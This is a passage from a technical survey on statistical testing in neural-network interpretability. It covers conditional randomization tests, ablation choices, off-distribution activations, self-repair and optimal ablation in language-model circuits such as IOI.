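4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times, and compute the p-value from the observed statistic's rank among all K + 1, as in a shuffling test.

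If Y is independent of X given Z, then Y adds no information about X beyond what Z provides. The real X is therefore one more draw from the distribution that produced the K artificial ones. All K + 1 versions are exchangeable, so the rank argument for shuffled labels applies again. T can be any statistic, including one from a complicated learning algorithm, and the tester doesn't need to know how Y depends on X and Z.

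In return, the tester must know the exact distribution of X given Z. Candès and colleagues say this shifts the burden of knowledge, since classical methods model the outcome and assume little about the other variables. They consider the assumption reasonable when experimenters set X themselves, as in gene knockout experiments, or have a lot of data on X and Z without outcomes.

Shuffling B among the prompts would be simpler, but it would break both B's link with A and any link with the output. B and the output have a correlation of about 0.9, so this test would return the smallest possible p-value. It would do the same if the network's output were equal to A, so that B had no effect. Candès and colleagues warn that p-values from such marginal tests are in general invalid for testing conditional independence.

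The conditional test avoids this mistake, but it can detect B's effect only if the term fires on at least one prompt in the sample. The chance of that is 55% with 1,000 prompts and 98% with 5,000.

The conditional randomization test keeps the network's recorded outputs and checks whether the real values of B fit them better than redrawn values do. An ablation instead reruns the network. A tester therefore chooses both whether to rerun the network and whether to resample B conditionally or marginally, and each combination tests a different hypothesis.

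| | Keep the recorded outputs | Run the network again |
|---|---|---|
| Draw B without regard to A | Is B associated with the output at all? | Does the output respond to B, even in combinations with A that prompts rarely produce? |
| Draw B given A | Does B carry information about the output that A lacks? | Does the output respond to B in the combinations that prompts ordinarily produce? |

### The interpretability randomization test

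*Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2020) adapted the idea to trained models by rerunning the model. The paper tests input features, such as an image patch or a word in a review, but the same reasoning applies to internal components.

They explain that ordinary conditional independence is a useless null hypothesis for a neural network because, like the strict null hypothesis about swaps, it would always be false. Almost any change to an input changes the output at least slightly. They instead test whether the output is surprising compared with the model's output when an uninformative value replaces the feature.

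The tester chooses a distribution Q of uninformative values, which may depend on the other features. For one input, the tester computes a statistic of the model's output, such as the score of the predicted class, then replaces the feature being tested with each of K draws from Q in turn. The tester runs the model on each altered input and computes a p-value from the rank of the original statistic. After testing every feature, the tester corrects the p-values for the number of tests.

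Burns and colleagues tried this on simulated data in which they knew the important features. Each feature had a 0.3 probability of coming from an "interesting" distribution centred on 4 and otherwise came from an uninteresting one. Draws from Q always came from the uninteresting one. The first model adds a fixed amount for each pair of features that are both large. The second is a small neural network trained to add up the absolute values of 25 features. Burns and colleagues used K = 100 and aimed to keep the share of false findings at or below 20%. The table gives the one-sided results.

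| Model | Features | False findings | Important features found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired thresholds | Independent | 0.2% | 39% |
| Paired thresholds | Correlated | 0% | 0% |
| Neural network | Independent | 14% | 98% |
| Neural network | Correlated | 13% | 72% |

The test kept false findings below the target in all four settings, but it found few or no important features in the threshold model, probably partly because it used only K = 100 draws. With that many draws, no p-value can be below 1/101, so the correction for that model's 100 features selects either at least five of them or none. The test will therefore usually find nothing for an input with only a few important features.

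Burns and colleagues also propose an approximate test that takes less computation, needing only one replacement per feature, and uses the selection rule from knockoffs. On Inception v3, an image classifier, the test selected 72 of 222 hand-drawn patches in 50 images. On a version of BERT trained to judge film reviews, it selected about 4% of 95,518 words, including "terrible" and "disappointed". The image results depended somewhat on the exact boundaries of the patches. When the researchers shifted automatically chosen boxes by one pixel in each direction, the boxes selected in two runs overlapped by 75% on average (the number selected in both runs divided by the number selected in either).

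The test has power only because Q is deliberately chosen to differ from the feature's true distribution given the rest of the input. If Q were that distribution, the real value would be one more draw from Q, and the p-value would be at or below 0.05 at most 5% of the time, however heavily the model relied on the feature. In the neural network simulation, the network uses every feature on every input, yet about 70% of the features count as unimportant because their values are ordinary. The test therefore identifies unusual values that affect the output rather than the parts of the input that the model uses.

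Ranking an intact run among 99 ablated runs has the same problem. If the replacements come from the activation's exact conditional distribution, the p-value is valid, but the test can't detect even a crucial component. If they come from another distribution, the intact run is not exchangeable with the ablated ones. A better approach is to run the network with and without the replacement and average the absolute change over many prompts and donors, which measures the size of the effect directly. The estimand then depends on whether the replacement is marginal or conditional.

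### Extrapolation or intervention

Researchers who study feature importance have long argued over this choice. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, object to measures that shuffle one feature and record how much a trained model's predictions worsen. When features depend on each other, shuffling creates combinations that never occurred in training, and the model has to extrapolate. In their example, a model that uses both sex and pregnancy status would have to make predictions for pregnant men.

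In one simulation, an outcome depended on ten features with known weights. When all the features were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked them above three others with the same weight, and often above one whose weight was 20% larger. This happened with random forests (averages of many decision trees) and neural networks, but not with linear models, which had learned the right function everywhere.

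A simpler simulation shows the cause. The outcome was the first of two correlated features plus a little noise, so the second had no effect. A random forest fit this relationship well where it had data. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, its trees averaged over distant data points, so its predictions also depended on the second feature. The predictions of neural networks trained on such data also varied most from one network to another in these corners. Hooker and Mentch recommend drawing the tested feature from its distribution given the others, or retraining the model without it.

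In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend marginal replacement. They distinguish a feature of the world from the value entered into a program. Age and income may be related in the world, but a user can change the age entered without changing the income entered. The entries cause the output, so measuring the effect of one entry means setting it while leaving the others alone. This breaks the dependence between the entries, as marginal replacement does.

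Their example is a program that takes two binary inputs and returns the first. The inputs are always equal and are 1 half the time. They divide credit for the output using Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could become known. When both inputs are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. If unknown inputs are drawn from their distribution given the known ones, each input receives a credit of 0.25, because knowing the second input reveals the first. If they are drawn from their marginal distribution instead, the first input receives the full 0.5 and the second receives nothing, which is correct because the program ignores the second input.

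The forest does respond to the useless feature in the empty corners, and shuffling measures that response correctly. But the response is a poor guide to the process that generated the data. Hooker and Mentch mainly want to understand that process, while Janzing and colleagues want to understand the program.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reach this conclusion with two experiments in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. In the first, loan applicants wanted to know which details to change so that a bank's model would predict a lower risk of default. Following the rankings from marginal replacement lowered the predicted risk much more than following the conditional rankings, which gave credit to details that the model ignored. The second experiment used gene activity in leukaemia patients, with a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Conditional rankings found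 more of the 40, because the model used only some genes from each correlated group and the conditional method spread credit to the rest.

The difference can be expressed as two formulas. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, use half the mean squared change in the model's output g when a new value X′ replaces the feature X:

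½ × average of [g(X′, other features) − g(X, other features)]²

If X′ comes from the marginal distribution, this is zero exactly when the model does not depend on X. If X′ comes from the conditional distribution, it measures the variance in the output that remains, on average, when every other feature is held fixed. In the example with A and B, the two versions give:

| Activation replaced | Marginal | Conditional on the other activation |
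|---|---|---|
| A | 1.14 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.14 | 0.0008 |

Under marginal resampling, B appears to matter about an eighth as much as A, almost entirely because of combinations that real prompts hardly ever produce. Under conditional resampling, B's measured effect falls to almost nothing, but A's also falls by more than 80%, even though the output equals A on 99.92% of prompts. Most of A can be predicted from B, so redrawing A given B usually changes it only a little.

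A circuit claim is about the model, which supports Janzing and colleagues' case for marginal resampling. But researchers usually want to explain how the network behaves on ordinary prompts, and its response to combinations of activations that never occur is not part of that explanation. An effect found with marginal resampling shows that the component can influence the output. To claim that it does so on ordinary prompts, the tester needs evidence from combinations that those prompts produce.

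Conditional resampling is especially risky in a sufficiency test, where the tester keeps the circuit and replaces everything else. Suppose someone proposes that the circuit in the example is B alone. If the tester redraws A given B, the new output has a correlation of 0.81 with the original, because the redrawn A still resembles the real one. B seems to reproduce most of the behaviour, although the network almost never uses it. With a marginal draw of A, the correlation is close to zero. Replacements in a sufficiency test should therefore not depend on the circuit's activations.

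### When conditioning leaves nothing to resample

Conditioning on more information makes the altered states more realistic, but in a network it soon makes the test useless. The prompt determines every activation, so an activation has only one possible value given the whole prompt. The redrawn value then equals the original, all K + 1 statistics are tied, and the conditional randomization test returns p = 1 whatever the component does.

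Conditioning on a layer's full state has the same effect. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard transformer language models with randomly initialised weights, different prompts produce different internal states at the last token with probability one. Training by gradient descent preserves this property. They also found no exceptions in billions of comparisons on six language models. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) confirms that the theorem's conditions hold for GPT-2. A layer's state therefore identifies the prompt and every other activation in the network. Exceptions are possible if someone rounds the weights or deliberately gives two tokens the same embedding.

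Conditioning on even a few neighbouring activations can make the test uninformative. Li and Janson note that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost completely. For two normal activations with correlation ρ, conditioning on one leaves a share 1 − ρ² of the other's variance, which is 19% at a correlation of 0.9, 2% at 0.99 and 0.2% at 0.999. As the correlation approaches 1, the replacement becomes so similar to the original that the network's output barely changes even if the component is essential, so a null result is little evidence about whether the component matters.

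### Matched donors

The tester has to condition on something coarser than the network's state, such as the prompt's template or a feature that the hypothesis assigns to the component. A tester can do this with matched donors, for example by taking replacements only from IOI sentences that use the same template and repeat a name in the same position, but have different names. The ablation then tests whether information about the names matters, given the template and the position.

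Comparing two levels of matching can isolate one kind of information. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, the control donor shares the main donor's rule but none of its tokens. Any behaviour the control restores therefore doesn't depend on the main donor's particular tokens, and the rest of the main donor's effect can be attributed to those tokens.

Matching makes ablations much milder. For the median head or MLP on IOI, Li and Janson's best constant did 88.9% as much harm as matched donors, which keep the sentence but use three different new names, and 17.7% as much as donors drawn at random. Matched donors conflict less with the rest of the network, but they also share most of their tokens with the original and so still carry information that may help with the task. Either difference could explain the milder effect. Li and Janson call this a partial ablation because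 of the information that remains. A small effect from a matched donor therefore can't show that a component is unimportant in general, because the component may carry something that the matching held fixed.

Suitable donors can also be hard to find. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes resampling as usually more realistic than simpler ablations if researchers have appropriate paired examples. Stricter matching quickly shrinks the pool of donors. With 1,000 IOI prompts spread evenly over 15 templates, each template has about 67. Matching on which name comes first leaves about 33, and also matching on the place, with 20 possible places, leaves one or two, possibly only the original prompt.

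Even well-matched donors can produce unrealistic states if the tester draws a separate donor for each component. In the example with A and B, suppose some feature of the prompt accounts for half the variance of each activation. Matching donors on that feature preserves only the part of the correlation between A and B that comes from it.

| Replacement | Prompts on which the term fires |
|---|---|
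| None | 0.08% |
| B, from any donor | 29% |
| B, from a donor matched on the feature | 13% |
| A and B, from two donors matched on the feature | 13% |
| A and B, from the same donor | 0.08% |

Taking both activations from one donor keeps them consistent with each other. Janzing and colleagues' marginal replacement similarly draws all the dropped input features together from their joint distribution. Using one donor for everything outside a circuit is therefore a sensible default, though the donor's activations may still be inconsistent with the circuit's own.

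Causal scrubbing uses separate donors to test whether a dependence between components matters. If A and B have separate donors and the loss rises, the network responds to how they are combined. The rise doesn't show how much of that response occurs on ordinary prompts. Repeating the test with a shared donor would help to separate that part from the response to combinations that ordinary prompts don't produce.

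### Why every conditional test needs an assumption

Exact conditional distributions are rarely available, and when Z is continuous, no useful test of conditional independence is valid for every possible null distribution. Shah and Peters (2018) proved this in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. If a test rejects with probability at most 5% for every continuous distribution in which X and Y are independent given Z, it also rejects with probability at most 5% for every continuous distribution in which they are not, so it is no better than rejecting at random. This holds for any sample size, even if all the variables are bounded.

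A continuous Z almost never takes the same value twice, so the tester can't hold it fixed and watch X and Y vary. Instead, the tester has to assume that observations with similar values of Z are comparable. But X and Y could both depend on differences in Z too small for any sample to reveal, and they would then look related even if they are independent given Z. Shah and Peters show that some dependent distributions are clearly different from every null distribution, but a test that guards against all the null distributions at once still can't detect them.

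There are two ways around the theorem. If Z takes only a few values, as a prompt template does, the tester can run an ordinary independence test within each value and combine the results. If the tester knows the distribution of X given Z, the conditional randomization test works. When Z consists of other activations, it is effectively continuous. A language model with a limited prompt length has finitely many possible activations, so the theorem does not strictly apply. But a tester will hardly ever see the same activation vector on two different prompts, so the practical difficulty is the same.

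Otherwise, the tester has to make assumptions. Shah and Peters propose predicting X from Z and Y from Z, then testing whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. This test is valid in large samples if the product of the two mean squared errors in estimating the true averages of X and Y given Z shrinks faster than 1/n. With 10,000 prompts and equally good predictions, each mean squared error would need to be well below 0.01. Even then, the test detects only some kinds of dependence. In the example with A and B, the term fires equally often when B is too high and when it is too low, so the prediction errors are uncorrelated and no number of prompts would reliably reveal the term.

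### Estimating the conditional distribution

Most recent work keeps the conditional randomization test and estimates the distribution of X given Z. *Domain-Adapted Diffusion Models for Conditional Independence Testing* (2026) uses half of the target data for the estimate and half for the test. The test is exact if the estimate is perfect. Otherwise, the usual bound on the false rejection rate is the nominal level plus the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any event. This distance is computed over the whole sample, so small errors on each prompt can add up to a large one over thousands of prompts.

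*Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (2026) finds this bound often too pessimistic, because it allows for the worst possible test statistic, and derives a smaller bound for statistics based on a predictive model's loss. As the model learns that X doesn't help to predict Y, its loss depends less on X, so errors in the redrawn values matter less. By contrast, *CRT* (2026), which uses outside data to improve the estimate, proves that its own bound can't be improved much in large samples. The two results are compatible if the worst case is possible but uncommon for sensible statistics. Even then, a tester who chooses a statistic for its power can't assume that it avoids the worst case.

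Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Multivariate Conditional Independence Using Exchangeable Sampling and Sufficient Statistics*, avoid estimating some of the unknown quantities. They assume that the variables follow a known family of distributions, such as the multivariate normal, with unknown parameters. They redraw X while holding fixed a summary of the data that contains all the information about those parameters, so the redrawn versions are exactly exchangeable with the real one. Their method also redraws a whole group of variables together, which would suit a group of attention heads that each have a weak effect. In one of their experiments with eight variables, a classical joint test had over 60% power, while separate conditional randomization tests with a correction for multiple testing had less than 15%. The exchangeability guarantee depends on the assumed family, and activations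 may not follow a normal distribution.

A simpler method is to group observations with similar values of Z and shuffle X within each group. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) notes that this is only approximately valid, because Z still varies within a group. The paper's own procedure is a further approximation, so it uses experiments with planted signals to check how the test behaves. Researchers testing circuits could do the same by simulating outputs that depend on A but not B and counting how often the test rejects.

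Estimation errors also affect ablations that rerun the network. If the tester in the example estimates the correlation between A and B as 0.8 instead of 0.9, the redrawn pairs trigger the extra term on about 1.8% of prompts, over 20 times the true rate. This replacement is still far more realistic than a marginal one, but most of the effect it measures comes from the estimation error.

### What full access to the network changes

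Researchers testing a circuit can set any activation to any value and observe the result, so they do not need to infer effects from recorded outputs or model how the output depends on the components. They can also record activations on as many prompts as their computing budget allows, which makes estimates of conditional distributions more accurate.

Controlling the prompts gives the greatest advantage. If a program generates the IOI sentences, the tester can fix the template and the position of the repeated name, draw new names, and run the network on the new sentences. The recorded activations are then exact draws from their distribution given the template and position. This satisfies the assumption of Candès and colleagues that the distribution is known, with no need to estimate it. Z also takes only a few values, so the theorem of Shah and Peters does not apply. For such tests, the assumption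 is easier to meet in a network than in most of the sciences for which statisticians designed the method.

The distribution of one activation given others depends on which prompts occur, so it cannot be derived from the weights alone. The weights also do not determine what to condition on. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes choosing between marginal and conditional replacement as often the most consequential modelling decision in Shapley-based attribution. The same is true of ablation, and a tester should state the choice as part of the null hypothesis.

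With natural text or images, no program can hold one feature fixed and vary the rest, so the tester needs another model to generate replacements. Burns and colleagues used one to fill in missing parts of images. The classifier they tested gave one picture of an airship a 97% probability of being an airship. Replacing the airship lowered this to 5%. Replacing an empty patch of sky lowered it from 97% to 81%, and the test selected the sky as important. The generated patch looked unrealistic, so the classifier was probably reacting to the replacement rather than to the loss of the sky.

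## Off-distribution activations: how they distort a test and how to detect them

The image classifier's output for an invented patch of sky illustrates a general problem. An ablation removes the information that an activation carries, but it can also create an off-distribution activation, an internal state that ordinary inputs rarely or never produce. Either the missing information or the unusual state can change the output, and the score doesn't show how much each contributed.

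Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the harm from misleading or conflicting replacements "spoofing".

Spoofing can outweigh the loss of information even in a very simple network. Suppose an activation h has a mean of 5 and a variance of 1 over ordinary prompts, the output equals h, and the loss is the squared change in the output.

| Replacement for h | Expected loss |
|---|---|
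| Its mean, 5 | 1 |
| Its value on an unrelated prompt | 2 |
| Zero | 26 |

Any replacement chosen without regard to the prompt gives a loss of at least 1, so that much is due to the missing information. Using a donor's value adds 1 to this minimum because the value is specific and usually wrong. Using zero adds 25 to the minimum because it removes the constant offset of 5, which carries no information about the prompt.

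Loss of information and unusual states can each make a component look more or less important than it is:

| Cause | Component looks too important | Component looks too unimportant |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of information | The ablation also removes information that the claim is not about | Another component carries the same information |
| Unusual internal state | The replacement switches on a pathway that is normally inactive | Later layers react to the ablation and compensate for it |

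### Why unusual states are common

Resample ablation uses activations that the network produced, but combining them can create a state that the network would not produce naturally. Suppose a network's natural states, each described by two numbers, fill a disc of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) lie on its edge. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, proved that such mixtures are always natural only if each number can take any of its values whatever the others are. Activations in a network depend on one another, so they rarely meet this condition.

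Grant and colleagues also examined three common interventions in Llama-based language models. One adds the average difference between two conditions to an activation, another replaces the activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and the third swaps a learned part of the activation. All three produced activations that differed measurably from natural ones.

Many of these differences are harmless because later computations may ignore them. Grant and colleagues call a difference pernicious if it activates hidden pathways or changes behaviour in contexts that the tester didn't examine. They stress that the harm depends on what the tester claims. An unusual pathway to the answer is acceptable if the claim is only that an intervention can control the output, but not if the claim is that the network ordinarily computes the answer this way.

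### Patches that switch on a dormant pathway

A tester can patch part of an activation, such as its value along one direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can produce the expected output by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x using three hidden units:

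H1 = x, H2 = 0, H3 = x

output = 0 × H1 + 2 × H2 + 1 × H3

Only H3 carries x to the output. H1 varies with x but has no effect on the output, and H2 is always zero, although changing it could change the output. The table shows what happens when the input is 1 and the donor input is 5.

| Taken from the donor | H1, H2, H3 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| H1 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| H2 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
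| H1 and H2 | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| H3 | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| The sum H1 + H2 | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |

The last patch raises the sum of H1 and H2 to the donor's value of 5 but leaves their difference at 1, so H2 becomes 2. The output is then exactly what a tester would expect if this direction carried x.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. In an MLP layer that contributes little to the circuit, they searched for a direction that seemed to encode the position of the names. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that patching this direction lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer raised it by 8%. Makelov and colleagues argue that such directions probably exist in most MLP layers between two communicating components, but they consider patches to the residual stream less prone to the problem.

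In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these effects as facts about how networks distribute information. They also criticise Makelov and colleagues' test, which keeps only the part of a direction that the output weights can read, and counts the direction as illusory if patching this part has a much smaller effect than patching the whole direction. In the copying network, the correct direction, H3, fails this test because its readable part moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, while that of the misleading direction moves it to 2.6. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales the readable part to unit length, and expect this to make H3's result even worse. But rescaling gives an output of 5 for both directions, so the test can't distinguish them in this example.

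Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patches in MLP layers gave the expected answer at most 4.2% of the time, although the model solves 91.6% of the original prompts. This is a good reason to doubt that the GPT-2 direction convincingly imitates a real feature. But it doesn't affect the copying network example, where the patch works only by activating a unit that is otherwise always zero.

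In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) studied the problem in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They added pathways that are inactive on every benchmark prompt, then switched them off to see which interventions depended on them. One intervention they tested was distributed alignment search, which uses gradient descent to find a direction that produces the expected answer when patched. In a task where the model chooses between "he" and "she", 81–100% of its successful patches got most of their effect from the added pathway when that pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual range. In a grammar task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47–76% in Qwen2.5-7B. A search for effective patches can therefore find a pathway that the model does not use on benchmark prompts, if one exists.

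Such routes seem less common in unmodified models. Liu and Chen looked for successful patches that depended heavily on later neurons leaving their usual range. They found none when they patched the whole residual stream at one position, and at most 0.8% for the other standard interventions. The main exception was in Qwen2.5-7B. When they barred the search from the most obvious directions, 49 of its 154 successes on the grammar task looked suspicious. But the method rarely detects cases in which only the combination of neuron values is unusual. It caught at most 2.6% of the planted cases of this kind, compared with 80–94% of those in which individual neurons left their usual range.

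### Self-repair

Later layers can also hide a component's importance by compensating for its loss, which researchers call self-repair. In the best-known case, backup heads copy the right name after a tester ablates the name mover heads. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues measured such effects in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) on 1,000 IOI prompts, with donors that contained three unrelated names. For each head, they ran both experiments that Heimersheim and Nanda recommend. The ablation effect is the fall in the logit difference when a donor activation is patched into a normal run, and the restoration effect is the rise when a normal activation is patched into a donor run.

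The interaction is the ablation effect minus the restoration effect, and it measures how much a head's influence depends on the rest of the network. Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), a name mover, had an ablation effect of only 0.29 but a restoration effect of 2.58. It ranks 12th of the 144 heads by ablation and first by restoration, so relying on ablation alone would greatly underrate it.

Restoration has the opposite weakness, so neither measure ranks all the heads sensibly. The heads that detect repetition have almost no restoration effect, because a donor sentence with three different names contains no repetition for them to detect and nothing that would make later heads use their signal.

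Some of the interaction is clearly compensation. Ablating head 10.2 normally lowers the logit difference by 0.05, but it lowers it by 0.31 once the name movers are removed. Head 11.2 switches from lowering the logit difference to raising it. Yet three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers have nearly the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. A negative interaction therefore doesn't prove that a head is a backup for a particular group. Ablating the head and the group together is a more direct test.

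The interaction can also make an ablation look too damaging. As in Shi and colleagues' knockouts, ablating the circuit alone did more harm than ablating every head. Replacing the activations of all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, but replacing only those of the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by about 4.8. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, but without it they push the model towards the wrong name.

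This problem can go unnoticed in artificial networks. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found almost no interaction in 99 of 129 programs compiled with Tracr. A method that works on compiled programs may therefore do much worse on trained models.

### What each ablation leaves in place

| Ablation | What remains | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing from the component | It removes constant offsets that later layers rely on |
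| Mean | Whatever is constant across the reference prompts | The average may be a value that no prompt produces |
| Resample | Whatever the original and donor inputs have in common | The donor's information may contradict the rest of the run |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least harm | The constant may be unnatural or trigger an unused pathway |

In 2024, Miller and colleagues reviewed seven circuit studies and found that no two had used the same ablation method. For the IOI circuit, some reasonable ablation choices gave scores below 0%. Ablating at every token position, instead of only where the circuit's definition required it, lowered the scores, while calculating the mean activation from more prompts raised them.

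Some of this variation comes from differences in what the ablations test rather than from distortion. In the Tracr program that computes the share of tokens that are the letter x, one edge carries only each token's position. The positions are the same for every input, so resample ablation leaves this information intact and the edge seems unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys the information and the edge seems essential. Earlier researchers had evaluated three circuit-finding algorithms that use resample ablation by comparing their results with a list of edges that was correct only for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used the list that was correct for resample ablation, all three algorithms found the circuit perfectly.

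Later work has found that the choice of donor also affects which components look important. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.92 between ablation and restoration effects when the donor swapped the two names. With three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15.

### Optimal ablation

The least harmful constant that Li and Janson compared with other replacements is the basis of optimal ablation, which they proposed in September 2024 to separate lost information from spoofing. Formally, the constant a* minimises the expected loss:

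a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M(X, a), M(X))

Here M(X) is the model's normal output on prompt X, M(X, a) is its output when the component's activation is set to a, and L measures the difference between the two outputs.

Let g(a) be the expected loss when the constant a replaces the activation. Optimal ablation uses the a that minimizes g. If the replacement is random but independent of the prompt, its expected loss is an average of g(a) over the possible replacements. An average can't be lower than the minimum, so optimal ablation does no more harm than zero, mean or ordinary resample ablation. Any extra loss under those methods is spoofing, since the optimal constant carries no information about the prompt either.

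No formula gives the constant, so researchers usually start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent. *MIB* fits constants on training prompts and stops when the loss on separate validation prompts no longer improves. Fitting the constants to the test prompts instead would make the ablation look less harmful than it is.

Li and Janson report several advantages:

- On IOI, they compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from carefully matched donors. The rank correlation was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for resample and mean ablation, and 0.59 for zero ablation.
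- For IOI circuits with 1,000 edges, the lowest loss they achieved was 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resample ablation.
- Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss than the IOI circuit that researchers had built by hand. Under the other methods, even smaller circuits had 84–85% less.
- In a study of how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, they ablated the subject of a sentence and then restored a few layers at a time. The most important group of five attention layers recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with 20.2% when random noise replaced the subject. Layers that seemed unimportant recovered less than they did with noise, so the contrast was sharper.

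The lower loss for circuits is weak evidence, because the method is designed to minimise loss. The method's agreement with matched donors and hand-built circuits is stronger evidence, although neither is a perfect standard.

The main objection is that the best constant may itself be off-distribution. If a head outputs 1 on half of all prompts and −1 on the other half, and the loss is the squared change in its output, the best constant is 0, which the head never produces. A later unit that responds only to values near 0 would then activate for the first time. If this unit helped with the task, the search would favour the constant that activates it, and the head would look less important than it is.

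Li and Janson acknowledge that optimal ablation may use mechanisms that the task didn't previously involve. They think this is unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity, but the backup heads in the IOI circuit are a reason to doubt that. Li and Janson also note that almost any change to one internal component creates a combination that the network never produces, so a tester can't require that every state be one the network produces naturally. A more realistic aim is to find out whether unusual states explain the result.

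Another approach is to train a network with randomly chosen components switched off, so that it learns to treat zero as "no information". This makes zero ablation more meaningful, but it produces a different network from the one the tester wanted to explain. It also tends to make components redundant with one another, which makes circuits harder to find.

### An exact p-value for an altered network

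Suppose a tester runs the copying network on 1,000 random inputs and flips a coin each time to decide whether to patch the sum H1 + H2. The statistic is the average squared difference between output and input in the patched runs, minus the same average in the unpatched runs. The tester shuffles the labels "patched" and "unpatched" 99 times. Because the tester assigned the patches at random, the test is exact. The output always equals the input in the unpatched runs and almost never does in the patched runs, so p will be 0.01, the lowest possible value.

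The tester is correct to reject the null hypothesis that the patch has no effect, but would be wrong to conclude that H1 and H2 normally carry x to the output. The p-value concerns the runs the tester created, and the dormant unit is active in nearly all the patched runs.

Sufficiency tests have the same problem. A circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour because the replacements outside it activate a pathway that happens to give the right answer. Grant and colleagues also constructed a case where a patch gives the expected answer in one context and a different, wrong answer in another. A tester who samples only from the first context can get a valid p-value and miss the failure.

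The following checks can help to show whether an effect found by ablation also applies to ordinary operation. None is sufficient alone.

### Distance from natural states

The simplest check is whether the patched states are unusually far from natural ones. In resample ablation, the replacement is itself a natural activation of that component, so the tester has to measure later states, where the replacement has combined with activations from the rest of the run. The tester can judge whether the distances are unusually large by comparing them with the distances for natural, unpatched states produced by new prompts.

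A fixed distance threshold can flag natural activations as off-distribution. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) measures Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for the spread and correlation of the activations, and by default flags any state with a distance above 2. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions. If its activations were normally distributed, a typical natural state would have a distance of about 28, so the default threshold would flag practically every state.

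Distance also doesn't show whether a difference matters. In the copying network, the harmless patch to H1 and H2 gives the state (5, 0, 1), which is 2.8 from the nearest natural state, while the misleading patch gives (3, 2, 1), which is 2.4 away. Liu and Chen found the same problem in language models. They checked how often a successful patch that relied on a planted pathway was further from natural states than a genuine success. Measured by distance to the nearest natural state, it was further in only 21–46% of comparisons on the "he" or "she" task, where chance would give 50%. They suggest that small, ordinary-looking changes could tip the decision through the planted pathways, while genuine changes often had to be larger.

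A better approach is to test whether the decision depends on unusual activity. Liu and Chen reran the patched network while keeping each later neuron within its range in natural runs with the same answer. The loss of confidence in the answer correctly identified 82–100% of such pairs when individual neurons had left their usual range, but 39–70% in the three larger models when only the combination of values was unusual. Restricting neurons can also trigger self-repair, which makes the result harder to interpret.

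### A classifier for patched states

A tester can train a classifier to distinguish patched states from natural ones and measure its accuracy on new prompts. A prompt's patched and natural states must both go in the training set or both in the test set. Otherwise, the classifier may recognise the prompt instead. Accuracy near 50% means this classifier can't tell the two kinds of state apart, though a better one might.

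A classifier trained to separate patched states from natural ones can detect unusual combinations that a simple distance misses, but it can overlook rare ones. If 5% of patched states are obviously abnormal and the rest are indistinguishable from natural states, even the best possible classifier is only 52.5% accurate. A tester needs about 3,000 new states to have an 80% chance of distinguishing this accuracy from guessing. But if each abnormal state changes the logit difference by 2, that 5% alone produces an average effect of 0.1. A classifier may also reach 100% accuracy by relying on a difference that the rest of the network does not use.

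Generative models of activations may let testers correct unusual activations as well as detect them. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained diffusion models on one billion activations from Llama models. To correct an altered activation, they add noise and then remove it in 20 steps, which moves the activation towards the natural distribution. When they applied this correction to activations altered to control the style or content of a model's text, the text became more fluent for the same strength of effect.

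A circuit tester could correct patched states in this way and check whether the effect survives. The correction may itself change the output, so the tester also needs to apply it to natural states as a control. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, processing natural activations this way raised the loss by 0.05. The diffusion model also processes one token's activation at a time, usually from a single middle layer, so it can't detect an activation that is normal by itself but inconsistent with the rest of the run.

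### A sham patch

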